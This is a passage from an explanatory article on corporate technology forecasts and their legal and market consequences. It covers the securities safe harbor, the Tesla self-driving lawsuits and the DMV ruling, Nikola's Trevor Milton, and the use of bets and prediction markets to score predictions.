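Ford's board replaced Fields in May 2017, after the company's shares had fallen by more than a third under his leadership. The deadline for his plan to build a car without a steering wheel was still four years away, so missing it can't have been the reason. He had already left when Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on the startup it had chosen to carry out the plan. In October 2021, as interim head of the car rental company Hertz, he announced an order for 100,000 Teslas.

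### What US law protects

Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, because companies had complained that shareholders sued whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell. The safe harbor covers only statements about the future, not the present or the past. A suit over a failed forecast is dismissed if the forecast was mere puffery, if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

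Adequate warnings are enough to protect a forecast. Read literally, the statute could protect even a forecast that the speaker knew was false. But the warnings have to describe real risks, and courts have rejected warnings that something "may" go wrong when it already had.

Courts also consider a statement's context. In August 2025 an appeals court rejected a suit over a drug company's advertising slogan, partly because the company had disclosed the details elsewhere, according to *Ninth Circuit Deems Company's Snappy Slogan Inadequate Support for Securities Fraud* (2025) by Cooley, the law firm that represented the company.

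Investors also have to show intent to deceive, or recklessness close to it. They must do so at the start of the case, usually before they can demand internal emails, so it is very hard to prove what an executive privately believed.

The safe harbor covers only private lawsuits under securities law. It doesn't apply to statements made in an initial public offering, to criminal charges, or to customers' claims that advertising misled them.

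### Tesla's shareholders

Two Michigan retirement funds sued over statements about self-driving that Musk and Tesla made from 2019 to 2023. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of their case. The judges held that at least four of the eight statements about when Tesla would reach full autonomy were clearly opinions. A sincerely held opinion isn't legally false just because it turns out to be wrong, and the investors hadn't given enough reason to think that Musk didn't believe the dates he gave.

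The investors cited letters to California's regulators in which Tesla had sounded much less confident. The judges answered that Tesla had never told the regulators the dates were impossible, and had explained that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". They also treated Tesla's repeated warnings to investors that the work might take longer as evidence against an intent to deceive.

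Musk sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares during the disputed period, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The judges did not think this showed fraud, because he sold after the bad news was out and needed the money to buy Twitter.

In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the investors' case against Tesla, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The case never went to trial, so the ruling doesn't establish that Musk believed his forecasts, only that the investors lacked strong enough evidence that he didn't.

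### Tesla's customers

Customers in California complain instead about Tesla's website, which said from October 2016 that its cars contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. That statement described the car as sold, and consumer law doesn't require buyers to prove that Tesla meant to deceive them.

In August 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let thousands of buyers sue Tesla together over a claim about self-driving. She noted that Tesla had not managed to "demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles", according to Insurance Journal (2025). On October 16, 2026, an appeals court threw out her order because the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the advertising was false, and the case is still pending.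 The buyers have asked a larger panel of the same court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

The ruling matters because each buyer lost thousands of dollars, less than a lawyer would cost. Electrek noted that many owners also signed contracts that require private arbitration. If they can't sue as a group, most will probably never sue.

### California's regulator

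California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had more success. On December 16, 2025, it found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department dropped the proposed manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its marketing.

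Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its software. By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so avoided a suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has sued to overturn the false advertising finding, which it says unfairly portrays it as a fraud, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Buyers got no money from the DMV's decision.

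### Trevor Milton and Nikola

Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck company Nikola, went much further than Musk. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

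Milton had said that Nikola's first truck "fully functions and works", although it lacked gears and motors. For a video that seemed to show it driving, staff towed it up a hill and let it roll down. He said Nikola was producing hydrogen cheaply when it was producing none. He also described reservations for its trucks as binding orders worth billions, although customers could cancel most of them at any time.

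These were all claims about the present. If Milton had instead predicted that Nikola would build a working truck within three years, with the usual warnings, investors would have had trouble suing him even if no truck ever appeared. Investors who believed the false claim that the orders were binding also had good reason to believe Nikola's revenue forecasts.

President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025, two weeks after prosecutors asked for nearly $700 million in restitution for shareholders (Axios, *Trevor Milton, convicted Nikola founder and Utah entrepreneur, pardoned by Trump*, 2025). The pardon meant he no longer had to pay it. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to a Trump campaign fund less than a month before the 2024 election (Ott, *Trump's pardon of disgraced Nikola founder Trevor Milton*, 2025).

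The pardon has not ended Milton's civil cases. In September 2026 a federal judge in Arizona ruled that investors can still sue him, and he failed to overturn a $167.7 million award that Nikola won against him, according to Lewis's *The Sins Not Even Trump Can Pardon* (2026).

The investors have recovered little so far. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay a $125 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which planned to pass some of it on to investors. But Nikola went bankrupt in February 2025. In the bankruptcy settlement, $43 million of the penalty became an ordinary unsecured debt, with only $4 million paid in cash, and another $40 million ranked behind other creditors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nikola Bankruptcy Appeal Tests the Reach of Trump's Pardon Power* (2026).

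Musk's best-known penalty also involved a claim about the present, his 2018 statement that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the SEC, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years. A jury later cleared him of fraud in an investor lawsuit, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Gets No-Fraud Jury Verdict Upheld in Suit Over Tesla Tweets* (2024).

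### Why optimism can pay

A confident forecast helps a company raise money and hire engineers, who often accept shares as part of their pay. It can also win over partners, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Developers write apps for a headset only if they expect people to buy it, and people buy it only if it has apps.

Competition also puts honest founders at a disadvantage. Suppose investors have learned that founders usually double their real chances of success, so they halve whatever they hear. A founder who truthfully claims a 20% chance will seem to have a 10% chance, and would have to claim 40% to be judged correctly. Founders therefore keep exaggerating even though investors expect it.

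Moving a deadline also lowers a company's value less than giving up does. If a robotaxi business will be worth $1 trillion once it works, and investors want a return of 10% a year, a two-year delay lowers its value today by about 17%. If the delay also makes investors cut the chance that it will ever work from 50% to 45%, the total loss is about 26%. Giving up would eliminate all of the value. Investors could therefore value Tesla highly without believing Musk's dates at all, as long as they think he will eventually succeed.

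### Do investors and audiences remember?

The best evidence that investors remember a poor record comes from studies of company profit forecasts. Hutton and Stocken's *Prior Forecasting Accuracy and Investor Reaction to Management Earnings Forecasts* (2009) found that share prices responded more strongly to forecasts from companies whose earlier forecasts had been accurate. Lee, Matsunaga and Park's *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover* (2012) found that chief executives with larger forecast errors were more likely to lose their jobs, whether their forecasts were too high or too low, but only at poorly performing companies.

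These results may not carry over to technology. A profit forecast gives a number that anyone can compare with the outcome within about a year, but a forecast about the next computing platform usually has no number and takes longer to check. By the time it fails, investors may be thinking about something else.

Audiences seem to like certainty. The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, says the surest way to build a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed people the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and one who gave more extreme probabilities. Most people preferred the more extreme adviser.

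*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with about 4,800 participants. People rated advisers lower for saying that they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a probability. If that holds outside the laboratory, an executive could say "I'm confident that there's a 70% chance" without lowering the audience's opinion of them.

### The case for bold targets

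Defenders of bold forecasts say that cautious ones would produce worse results. Locke and Latham (2002) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. Tesla fits this view. It reached 5,000 Model 3s a week at the end of June 2018, six months late, but it might well have taken longer if its deadline had been December 2018.

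The effect is weaker for complex tasks, however, and inventing something that nobody knows how to make is very complex. Sitkin and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Paradox of Stretch Goals* that seemingly impossible targets help mainly organizations that have recently done well and have resources to spare. They add that struggling organizations are the most tempted to set such targets but are likely to be harmed by them.

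A difficult goal also doesn't have to be a public forecast. A chief executive can tell engineers to finish in 2027 and tell customers to expect the product in 2029. The engineers would have the same target, and nobody would pay in advance for a product two years further away than they thought. But the company would lose the help that an earlier public date gives it in raising money and attracting partners, so motivating engineers is only part of what these forecasts are for.

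### Scorecards, bets and prediction markets

Outsiders can now check many of these predictions. Hudson Labs' list of Musk's statements, the AI Forecast Ledger and Luu's essays all score other people's predictions. Rodney Brooks and the State of AI Report grade their own predictions every year.

A bet makes a wrong forecast cost money. Since 2002, the website Long Bets has hosted a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Executives rarely accept such challenges. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2029, and other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't take the bet.

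Losing a bet doesn't always change a forecaster's mind. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet in 1980 that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, lost, and paid. In 1968 he had predicted mass famine, and in 2015 he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. Traders have bet on Tesla's self-driving launches in these markets. The markets work less well for the ten-year forecasts that executives like to make, because a contract's price would understate the chance unless the market paid interest. Without interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents today if savings earn 4% a year.

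A contract with a penalty gives the speaker the most direct reason to be accurate. In 2017 Musk promised to deliver a giant battery to South Australia within 100 days of signing the contract, or provide it for free. Tesla finished on time, but about half of the battery was already in place when the 100 days began. This suggests that Musk chose his deadline more carefully when a miss would have cost Tesla the whole price.

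No scorecard, bet or prediction market is known to have changed what an executive says in public. Elon Musk acknowledged his record on a call with investors in July 2023, when he called himself "the boy who cried FSD", referring to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In the same remarks he predicted that the software would be better than a human driver by the end of that year. His later forecasts became vaguer, from half of the US population in July 2025 to "widespread" in May 2026, but there is no evidence that criticism was the reason.

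Regulators have had a clearer effect, at least on advertising. Tesla changed its product names in California after the DMV brought its case. In October 2026 it also dropped its "Self-Driving" branding to satisfy regulators in Europe, according to a Claims Journal headline.
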